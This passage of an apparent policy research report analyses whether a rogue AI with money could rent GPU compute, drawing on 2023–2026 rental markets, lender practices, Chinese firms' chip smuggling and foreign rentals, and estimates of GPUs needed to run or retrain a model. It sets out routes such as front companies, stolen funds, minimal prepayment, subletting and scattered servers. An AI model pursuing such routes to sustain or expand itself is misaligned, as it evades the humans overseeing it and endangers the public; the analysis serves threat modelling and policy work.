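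Favouritism is probably only part of the explanation, since some of the other cloud companies had ordered their chips too late. It also may not have hurt people who wanted to rent GPU time, because Nvidia supplied several newer companies, which gave unknown renters more sellers to try. Those sellers, not Nvidia, chose their customers, and Sacra's *CoreWeave Nvidia access advantage* describes customers who turned to CoreWeave because they couldn't get enough H100s from the big clouds.

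### Getting to the front of the queue in 2023

Knowing the right investor was one way to get compute. Cheah lists venture capital funds among the buyers who made long H100 reservations in what he calls the "land grab" of 2023. A fund that rented its GPUs cheaply to companies it had backed, in exchange for shares, could well have refused a higher offer, at full market rent, from a stranger. This obstacle didn't last, because the funds' spare capacity later reached the resale market.

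Start-ups could also get access sooner by signing for three to five years at $4 or more per GPU per hour, typically paying 50% to 100% upfront. Cheah says that companies building image generators were especially likely to do this, because early access to a new cluster let them finish a model in time to raise their next round of funding. At $4 per GPU per hour, one eight-GPU node costs about $841,000 for three years. A rogue AI that saved all of its $100,000 a month would have needed between four and nine months to make the advance payment on that node.

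The older cloud companies wanted the money early because they remembered the cryptocurrency boom, when GPU rents soared and then collapsed. Suppose a customer signed a three-year contract in August 2023 at $4 an hour per GPU and stopped paying after one year. By then short rentals cost at most $2 an hour, so a seller who found a new tenant at $2 would lose $2 an hour for the remaining two years, or about $35,000 per GPU. If the first customer had paid half upfront and owed the rest at $2 an hour, the new tenant's rent would replace the missing payments, as long as the machines didn't stand empty.

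Money bought priority in 2023 if the buyer had a lot of it at once. But the start-ups that paid had investors and founders whom a seller could look up, so their success is weaker evidence of what an anonymous company could have bought with the same cash.

### Who rents what in 2026

SemiAnalysis divides today's rental market into three parts by length of commitment. Rentals of under three months, including on-demand and spot, are often capacity the seller has left over. The middle part covers contracts from three months to about three years. Companies built around AI and the smaller AI labs mostly sign for one to three years, while one-year contracts also attract ordinary businesses and large buyers who have run short of capacity elsewhere. The longest contracts, of four or five years, go mostly to AI labs, which take clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is enough for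 about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The labs often help design these clusters, including the networking and storage.

A new buyer would find it easiest to start with short rentals, which have posted prices and require no commitment, but those were the first to sell out in early 2026. Longer contracts were little help, because the big labs had begun signing shorter deals in addition to their four- and five-year ones. The labs were also renewing their leases on older H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips never came back onto the market, where a newcomer could more easily have bid for them.

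Until late 2025, neoclouds competed on price to keep their machines busy. By April 2026 they could ask for more money upfront and longer commitments, and could choose contract start and end dates to suit their own inventory. SemiAnalysis describes them taking time to assemble the best set of clients for each cluster while prices rose.

Smaller labs and AI companies responded by offering more than 20% upfront on contracts of over four years, which had been unusual for deals of that length. This made advance payment less useful for getting compute sooner, because an unknown buyer who puts down 20% gains no advantage over a well-known company that has done the same.

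### SpaceX's two largest tenants

Anthropic rents xAI's data centres under a contract with SpaceX, which operates them. Under the terms agreed in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, quoted by Willison (2026). In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, according to *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026).

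According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's original deal covered roughly 325,000 GPUs, which works out at $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google's rate comes to $11.46. The age of the chips may explain much of the gap, because Anthropic's deal included Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with a mixture of Nvidia generations.

The compute became available for reasons particular to SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites, more than ten miles away, and couldn't make it work well for its own model, Grok. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX asked for a short deal with Anthropic because he thought it might need the compute back (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). Google wanted temporary capacity for its business AI service. Its contract allows either side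 to leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

Anthropic and Google both compete with Grok, and SpaceX rented to them anyway, which suggests that a large enough payment can outweigh a seller's other objections. However, the contracts also gave SpaceX expected revenue to show investors when it was about to sell shares to the public. Fortune calculates that the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Investors had good reason to believe that Anthropic and Google would pay, and they would have given much less weight to the same promise from a company they had never heard of.

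Even a well-known customer pays more for compute at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that this cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year commitments. An unknown buyer who needed compute as quickly would be unlikely to get a better price.

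### Why lenders care who the customer is

Many neoclouds borrow to buy their GPUs, and their lenders want to know who will rent them. Lockwood explains how this usually works at CoreWeave. The company signs a customer, then borrows to buy the GPUs that customer needs. The lender takes both the GPUs and the contract as security, and the customer's payments clear the debt by the end of the contract. CoreWeave's contracts are mostly "take-or-pay", so customers owe rent whether or not they use the machines. Committed contracts of this kind, typically for two to five years, brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*.

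A compute provider's interest rate depends partly on who its customer is. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, found that CoreWeave pays an effective 7% on a loan that relies on a contract with Meta. It pays 9% to 11% on more recent loans that it guarantees itself, and 15% on a loan from July 2023, when lenders had less experience with the business.

This difference is small when spread over the hours a GPU runs. If a lender finances 70% of the roughly $50,000 it costs to set up an H100, each extra percentage point of interest costs the owner $350 a year, or 4 cents per GPU-hour. The four points between 7% and 11% add 16 cents, about 7% of the March 2026 contract price. A rogue AI could easily pay that, so if lenders simply charged more when they didn't recognise a customer, its lack of standing would add only a modest expense.

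It is harder if a lender won't accept the contract at all, because the seller would then have to buy the GPUs with its own money or find a different customer, and finding one is easy in a shortage. Lenders have become somewhat more flexible. In August 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, although the contracts behind it average only three. Its earlier loans had generally relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that CoreWeave paid more than on other recent loans because its customers might not renew and it might not find new ones on similar terms. But CoreWeave described those customers as leading companies in AI, finance and technology, so the lenders' risk came more from the length of the contracts than from who had signed them.

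Some sellers don't depend on a customer's credit. SpaceX finances chips on its own credit, at about 8.3%, so it can accept tenants who may leave after 90 days. An owner who has already paid for its GPUs is in a similar position. Such sellers are freer to accept an unknown customer.

Providers may not want a small deal, because large deals are cheaper to sell. A neocloud that rented out 24,000 GPUs one eight-GPU node at a time would have to check and bill 3,000 customers, whereas a single lab could rent them all. SemiAnalysis gives the reduced sales effort as one reason neoclouds like five-year deals. It matters less to a marketplace, where software handles most of each sale.

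### Paying in advance with no history

Suppose a rogue AI has plenty of cash and acts through an unknown company. It could remove the seller's risk of nonpayment by paying for the whole contract in advance. Even a partial prepayment could help the seller with its financing. If a lender finances 70% of a $50,000 GPU, the owner has to find the other $15,000. A quarter of the price of a three-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour would roughly cover that, at about $15,400 per GPU.

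Prepayment removes the seller's risk, but a customer who has paid for three years has to trust the seller to deliver throughout, and sellers sometimes fail. Anthropic warned investors that if its providers lose their financing, capacity it has contracted for may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Amended*. Large customers negotiate protection against this. Google's contract gave SpaceX until 30 September to deliver the agreed number of GPUs, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*.

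An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sign such a contract itself or sue when a seller breaks it. Its company could sue, but a court case would raise questions about who owns the company. If the seller found out what its customer was, it could switch off the machines, and the AI would have little hope of a refund. A rogue AI therefore has a strong reason to prepay as little as possible, just when sellers want strangers to prepay as much as possible. Short rentals would suit it better, but they are the first to become unavailable in a shortage.

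Prepayment also would not establish who the customer is. A seller worried about sanctions, or about the harm a customer might do with the machines, would still be worried after being paid. A very large payment from a company with no visible business might make the seller more worried.

Priority in the queue is harder to judge. Renting 24,000 GB300s for five years would cost $2.4 billion at about $2.30 an hour each, the lowest long-contract rate implied by 2026 deals. A 20% payment would be $484 million, which the cryptocurrency that North Korea reportedly stole in 2022 would have covered. But a seller could get the same 20% from Anthropic, along with a contract that a bank would lend against and a fair chance of renewal. A buyer with stolen money would have to offer more, perhaps much more. None of the large 2026 deals described here went to a buyer without a reputation, so we can't tell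 from them what price, if any, would have been enough.

### Renting from another tenant

A buyer without standing might rent from a tenant who has it, such as one of those subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026. The original tenant has already satisfied the cloud company and committed to the long contract, and the subtenant's rent reflects this. Where a sublet is available, standing becomes one more cost in *p*, and the binding constraint is money.

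AI labs do something similar on a much larger scale. A hyperscaler often signs the contract with a neocloud and resells the compute to a lab, keeping a share of the revenue. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply because its direct customer, the hyperscaler, has excellent credit. So even a lab with billions of dollars may find it worthwhile to pay a company with better credit to sign the contract.

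SpaceX's prices give a rough idea of how much more a minor customer can pay. Until its price cuts in November, it quoted small customers about a third more for Blackwell chips than Google's rate of $11.46 an hour. Part of that difference was for the shorter commitment and smaller order, so the premium for being unknown was probably less than a third.

Subletting is limited, however, because tenants have less compute to spare in a shortage. The labs with the biggest clusters were renewing their leases and looking for more. A tenant may also have to answer to the cloud company for whatever runs on the machines it rents, which gives it a reason to vet subtenants as the cloud company would.

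A compute provider will probably question a customer more carefully when it has more money at stake. A start-up that sublets one spare H100 node for a month risks about $14,000 in rent, which it can ask for in advance. A hyperscaler that signed for 24,000 GPUs on a stranger's behalf would be liable for at least $2.4 billion over five years.

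## What money bought for buyers shut out by law: Chinese firms under US export controls

Since October 2022, US law has barred sellers from supplying Chinese AI companies with the best AI chips at any price. These companies are the closest real example of rich buyers whom sellers have to refuse, and they have still obtained a lot of compute.

### What the law has barred

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department blocked exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits. Nvidia could sell these legally for about a year, until the department banned them too. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion over that year. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply advanced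 chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The rules on sales have since loosened in places. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licensed sales, including that shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what US customers receive. The US has approved some sales of the H200, but Parekh notes that it has never approved Nvidia's top Blackwell chips for China.

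Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole that a new rule closes. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's parent company is American.

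Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount in a unit of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s for a data centre or a linked group of data centres. Renting that many would cost $1.3 million a month at the March 2026 contract price. The remote-access rule therefore doesn't cover rentals on the scale of the 58 H100s that a rogue AI with $100,000 a month could afford, even if the customer is Chinese.

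### How many restricted chips reached China

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. They based this on news reports of how many vendors were selling banned chips and how many chips each sold. The evidence was thin, so their range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

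Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total smuggling in two ways and combines the results. The first estimate starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the total. The second estimate is based on vendors and their sales in China, much like Grunewald and Fist's.

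Aqib Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to cover 2025. His figure roughly agrees with Epoch AI's, but half of Epoch AI's method also builds on the CNAS work, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

SemiAnalysis uses a different method, tracking where AI chips are made and where they go. Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster, this would be about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer, more powerful chips.

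| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | to November 2026 | more than 1.5 gigawatts | none given |

Outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis' private data, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the figure with public trade statistics. The value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them. Some of the servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export. But those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for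 an ordinary server. The paper estimates the trade visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

The sums in US prosecutions are also large. In March 2026 prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Supermicro over servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, although Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total did. A co-founder of Supermicro has pleaded not guilty. In October the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over servers worth more than $300 million (*5G CATS*, 2026; Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

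The Supermicro case may also affect Epoch AI's estimate. On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment, which alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Epoch AI had counted Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, and together they make up almost 90% of the compute in its list of diverted chips. If some chips appear in both cases, the list counts them twice.

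### What a smuggled chip cost

Sources disagree about how much extra buyers paid for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged.

The difference in markups seems to come mostly from what the dealers paid. One dealer on Epoch AI's list resold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, or about $51,500 each, roughly twice the $25,000 it had paid per chip. Another resold 4,800 for $230 million, or about $48,000 each, a markup of 28%. A Chinese company ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. Prices in all three deals were similar, at 20% to 30% above the $40,000 that Tom's Hardware estimated for an H100.

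Even the larger premium, $25,000, adds only 57 cents an hour when spread over five years of constant use. The shortage of 2025–26 raised the hourly price of a one-year rental by 65 cents between October and March, so the ban on buying H100s cost these buyers slightly less per hour than the shortage later cost ordinary customers.

Buying compute legally could cost more than buying it on the black market. Before the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of this weaker chip, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the export rules. By Epoch AI's measure, those chips provided as much compute as 220,000 H100s, at about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. That is well above the black-market price of an H100, though the H20 is better at running models than this measure suggests.

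Chinese companies didn't bid the price of smuggled chips much higher, as desperate buyers might have. One likely reason is that the biggest companies had legal options, including the H20 and rental abroad, and a lot to lose from being caught. The black market was also poorly suited to very large orders. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

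### Renting in South-East Asia

The smuggling estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Renting may have given the largest of these companies more compute than smuggling did. Parekh, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani Cloud has in Malaysia. The servers in the whole Supermicro case were worth about the same amount, and Epoch AI equates them to about 141,000 H100s. ByteDance also reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of another data-centre company, DayOne.

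This trade was mostly legal, although Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes contestable claims about the status of some earlier arrangements. Nvidia asked its cloud partners outside China to limit the share of their business that came from Chinese customers, but the limits varied between 30% and 49%, which left plenty of room for those customers.

The November rule disrupted the trade within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says the firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Data centres already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027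 to get a licence or stop serving them.

The controls were much more effective once they applied to sellers of rented compute, at least at first. A data centre that breaks the rules still needs Nvidia, its bank and the US government, whereas a smuggled server keeps working even after the authorities discover it.

### What Chinese labs still lacked

DeepSeek's founder has said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In July 2026 another leading Chinese lab, Moonshot, stopped taking new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because it didn't have enough compute (Shen, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026). In November DeepSeek's free users complained of new daily limits, which some hit in under two hours (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, 2026).

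Complaints like these don't prove that the controls caused the shortage. OpenAI was also short of compute in 2026, and no law stopped it from buying chips. Demand in China was also growing quickly, and Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that daily token use there nearly quadrupled in the six months to June.

The totals are better evidence. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, the whole country had about 2 million. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million. All of China's AI companies had to share the country's total, although renting chips abroad would narrow their gap with OpenAI.

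Money may explain some of this. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and puts the country's build-out at only 15% to 20% of the US level. But companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them, so the controls may be partly responsible for the low spending.

The ban made chips more expensive for Chinese companies and limited how many they could get, but it didn't cut off the supply. In the formula min(*M*/*p*, *A*), it raised the price *p* by roughly 20% to 100% for buyers of smuggled chips. The number available, *A*, was still high enough to fill orders of hundreds or thousands of chips, so money was the main limit for buyers who wanted that many. A company that wanted as much compute as OpenAI was limited by access, because even the total supply of smuggled chips would not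 have been enough.

The limit on scale also held Chinese models back less than one might expect from the chip totals. According to Huxiu, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of computer tasks in October 2026.

### Would a rogue AI do better or worse?

A rogue AI would lack the legal status, staff, bank accounts and years of revenue that helped Chinese companies. It would have to work through hired people or a front company, so it would probably pay more than those companies did and find fewer sellers.

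A rogue AI would also lack the friendly government that Chinese firms have. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, and Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for them on three Chinese websites. Few governments would knowingly let companies sell compute openly to a rogue AI, though Wijk thought some might have looser rules than others.

Chinese companies can also use domestic chips. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips, although production problems still limit the supply. In mid-2025 Grunewald and Fist rated the best banned chip at two to three times the performance of the best Chinese one. A rogue AI could perhaps rent Huawei chips too, but nobody would build chip factories to supply it.

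The smuggling estimates also come from a period of weak enforcement. The US agency responsible had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and a single officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers could probably outspend the agency by more than fifteen to one. Governments would presumably try harder if they knew a dangerous AI was at large, so the Chinese experience probably overstates what such an AI could buy.

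But a rogue AI might need very little compute. A budget of $100,000 a month would rent 58 H100s, or 29 if providers charged a rogue AI double. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute is more than 11,000 times the larger figure, and one student on its list handled just six H100s. Export controls can leave Chinese companies with too few chips to match OpenAI but still far more than a small group of AI copies would use.

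A rogue AI could also rent chips in any country, so it wouldn't have to get them across a border. It would also be harder to recognise than a Chinese firm. The November rule requires data centres to investigate whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, but that would not reveal an AI operating through an American company.

Most of the evidence that money can overcome a ban comes from chips that buyers took into China, out of the sellers' reach. A rogue AI would more likely rent chips, which would leave the seller in control of them, and this may be the biggest difference between a rogue AI and the Chinese firms. For almost all of the period since 2022, sellers were allowed to rent chips to Chinese companies, so those companies' success in renting is weak evidence of what a banned tenant could get by paying more.

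## How the answer changes with the amount of compute sought

Keeping one copy of a rogue AI running takes far fewer GPUs than training a successor. The two tasks also involve different sellers and contracts, so money could be the binding constraint on one and access on the other.

### How many servers one copy needs

Greenblatt guessed that one copy of a future model would need eight to twelve servers, assuming its weights would take up about 5 terabytes after compression to half a byte each. Another commenter in the 2024 thread assumed 10 trillion weights at one byte each, or 10 terabytes, spread over 20 eight-GPU servers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one server holds 640 gigabytes, and the weights alone would fill almost 16 servers. The other four leave room for the working memory the model needs to track the text it is processing. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per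 GPU-hour, those 160 GPUs would cost about $274,000 a month.

The commenter wanted to know whether servers in different places could run such a model together over ordinary data-centre internet connections. Each server would hold one slice of the model and pass its result for each token to the server with the next slice. If that result takes up about 32 kilobytes and the connection carries 1 gigabyte a second, then

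1 GB/s ÷ 32 kB per token ≈ 30,000 tokens per second

The commenter halved this to 15,000, because real connections rarely run at full speed.

The chips must also be able to keep up. The commenter assumed a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for any one token, in this case a quarter. A model does about two operations for each parameter it uses, so each server's share of the work is

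2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token

At 15,000 tokens a second, this comes to 3.75 × 10^15 operations a second, or 20% to 25% of what eight H100s can do. The slow connections would waste most of the chips' capacity, but the commenter thought the arrangement would probably work.

Distance also causes delays. If each hop between cities took 20 milliseconds (an invented figure), a token would need 0.4 seconds to pass through all 20 servers. A single line of reasoning could then produce at most 2.5 tokens a second, and 10,000 tokens would take more than an hour. To reach 15,000 tokens a second in total, the AI would have to run about 6,000 lines of reasoning at once. That might suit a fraud aimed at thousands of people, but not a hacking attempt that depended on quick reactions.

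The tokens would be expensive, too. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, 160 H100s would cost $376 an hour and process 54 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens would cost about $7. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million for the billions of tokens it used each week. A rogue AI that sold its model's output at that price would lose money, but it might not if it used the tokens for something more valuable.

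Models in use in 2026 may be much smaller than 10 terabytes. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models might have about 3.6 trillion parameters and use about 450 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 3.6 terabytes. With a similar share of memory left free, it would need eight H100 servers, or 64 GPUs, at about $110,000 a month.

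Newer chips reduce the number of servers further. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-GPU servers would be enough. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave hourly prices of $10.85 for a B300 and $2.95 for an H100 on 28 November. At those prices, the two B300 servers would cost about $127,000 a month, only slightly less than the $138,000 for the eight H100 servers. With compression to half a byte per parameter, which can make a model slightly worse, the model would fit on one B300 server for about $63,000 a month.

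Newer chips help mainly by reducing the number of sellers that must accept the AI. They also avoid the bandwidth problem, which would be worse for this model than for the one in the thread. Each of eight scattered H100 servers would do only about 110 billion operations per token, so a connection that carried 15,000 tokens a second would limit each server to about 11% of its capacity. The commenter had warned that slow connections would be a bigger problem for models that use a smaller share of their parameters. Servers in the same data centre don't have this problem, because even the ordinary network there typically carries 25 to 50 gigabytes a second.

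Nesov infers these sizes from prices and hardware, and they could be far off. He estimated that Opus 4 used 650 billion parameters per token until Anthropic revealed in December 2026 how little compute it used to train most of its recent models. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are probably larger.

### How many GPUs a training run needs

The 2023 US executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations is a convenient size for a large training run. In theory, an H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, then

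10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds ≈ 70 million GPU-hours

A workload of about 70 million H100-hours costs about $165 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour. It would take 5,000 H100s about 19 months, and 24,000 about four months. The 160 GPUs that could run a 10-terabyte model would take 50 years.

Sastry and colleagues assumed that H100s would run more slowly in practice, which gave 94 million GPU-hours for the same run. Using 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast, could bring the total closer to 35 million. So the run might cost from about $80 million to $220 million.

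Only the largest developers could have afforded such a run in 2023, and it was reasonable to expect that later frontier models would need much more. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Many used far less, according to a post by his colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The 10^26 figure also covers the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

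backslashN considers this very bad news for international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large clusters. If a leading model takes less than 10^26 operations to train, a smaller and less conspicuous cluster can produce one. The executive order's threshold would also have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Nesov was less alarmed. He pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models having used more, and guessed that the first Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He estimated that efficiency gains since then would let an equally good model be trained with a third as many. If he is right, a newcomer would still have to spend about $165 million to rent the compute to match Fable 5.

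The final training run is also only part of the cost. EconoTimes reported that Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor, argued that total training bills could keep growing even if the final run eventually cost almost nothing, because developers test so many methods first. A rogue AI that had to develop its own methods would need to pay for these experiments, though it could avoid some of them by stealing a lab's methods.

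However, a rogue AI that has its own weights could train itself further instead of starting from nothing, as Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic do with their existing models. Suppose a useful improvement took a tenth of a full run, or 7 million GPU-hours. This would cost $16.5 million and take about two months on 5,000 H100s, or five years on 160. An AI with a few servers could make small adjustments to itself but couldn't keep up with developers who retrain their models several times a year.

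### Money or access at each size

In the table, the buyer is a front company with no history and enough money for the rent shown. "Money" means that the company would probably get the GPUs within a few months if it could also pay extra where necessary, so the obstacle would be a lack of funds. "Access" means that it would probably fail even if it paid extra. These are judgements based on how sellers behaved between 2023 and 2026, because the public record doesn't include rental attempts at every size.

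| GPUs | What they could do | Monthly rent at $2.35 (March 2026) | Usual contract | Limit in a tight market | Limit in a slack market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Run one copy of a model with up to about 500 billion parameters | $13,700 | On-demand, spot or under three months | Money | Money |
| 64 | Run one copy of a model the size Nesov guesses for Opus 4 | $110,000 | A few weeks to a year | Access for one cluster, money for scattered servers | Money |
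| 160 | Run one copy of a 10-terabyte model | $274,000 | Three months to three years | Access for one cluster, possibly money for scattered servers | Money |
| 5,000 | Do 10^26 operations of training in 19 months, or run 31 copies of a 10-terabyte model | $8.6 million | One to three years, partly paid in advance | Access | Access for one cluster, money for scattered servers |
| 24,000 or more | Do 10^26 operations of training in four months or less | $41 million or more | Four or five years | Access | Access |

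Eight GPUs are the easiest case. Even in early 2026, a buyer could get them by paying enough, but an AI with exactly $13,700 a month might have found nothing it could afford.

For 64 or 160 GPUs, the answer depends largely on whether they must be in one cluster. SemiAnalysis' search for 64 H100s during the 2026 shortage shows how hard it was to find even a small cluster. An AI that could tolerate slow connections between servers might instead rent 20 single servers from 20 owners, but this would still be difficult if most owners had sold out. In the 2024 glut, clusters of this size were plentiful, and a stranger with money had a good chance of renting one.

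At 5,000 GPUs, the usual contract also requires a large upfront payment. If the buyer pays a quarter in advance, as SemiAnalysis assumes, a one-year contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour requires about $330,000 upfront for 64 GPUs and $26 million for 5,000. There are also few companies to rent from at this scale. In a ranking of GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis judged that CoreWeave was the only company outside the hyperscalers with experience of reliably running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s. Others have since caught up to some extent, but a buyer refused by the few large companies can't turn to a hundred small ones instead.

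The rent for 24,000 GPUs is based on H100s, but most deals of that size are for newer chips on long contracts. GB300s rented for $2.30 to $4.45 an hour on long contracts in 2026, so 24,000 of them would cost between $40 million and $78 million a month. The largest tenants pay far more. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX had delivered all the compute in their agreement.

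### Why the dividing line depends on the links

On 28 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting significantly more expensive. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) notes that not every large deployment necessarily cost more, since Musk was describing clusters with the strong links that training needs. Musk also said that SpaceX's average price per GPU was rising.

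Musk had a reason to say so, because SpaceX had just cut its prices for small clusters and a rise in the average would reassure its investors. But other evidence supports part of his account. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026). Baker's observation that buyers couldn't find enough clusters of 1,024 GPUs or more, even at a premium, fits with rising prices for linked clusters.

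The prices that EconoTimes published on the same day moved in different directions. In the week to 28 November, the price of the B300 fell by 5.7%, but prices of older chips rose, by 2.1% for the H100, 4.7% for the B200 and 14.7% for the H200. One week is a short period, and these prices don't distinguish small deployments from large ones.

Musk's figure of 5,000 GPUs and Baker's of 1,024 seem to conflict, because 2,000 GPUs would be cheap by Musk's figure but scarce by Baker's. Both can be right if how the GPUs are connected matters more than how many there are. A rogue AI could run 31 separate copies of an Opus-sized model on 2,000 GPUs in loosely connected servers, which were getting cheaper. To train a model on 2,000 GPUs, it would have to compete with AI developers for linked clusters.

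SpaceX made the same distinction in its own business. On 5 December Musk advertised for other companies' GB300s to run Grok, so that SpaceX could use the unrented part of its newest data centre entirely for training. He wanted only machines that were already operating and had strong software and physical security.

自由時報 also reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, falling prices didn't mean weak demand. AI developers and hyperscalers had taken almost all new capacity on five-year contracts, so for most of 2026 there was little trading in contracts shorter than three years. The price cuts therefore applied to a small part of the market. A rogue AI would have shopped in that part for a few servers, but not for 24,000 GPUs.

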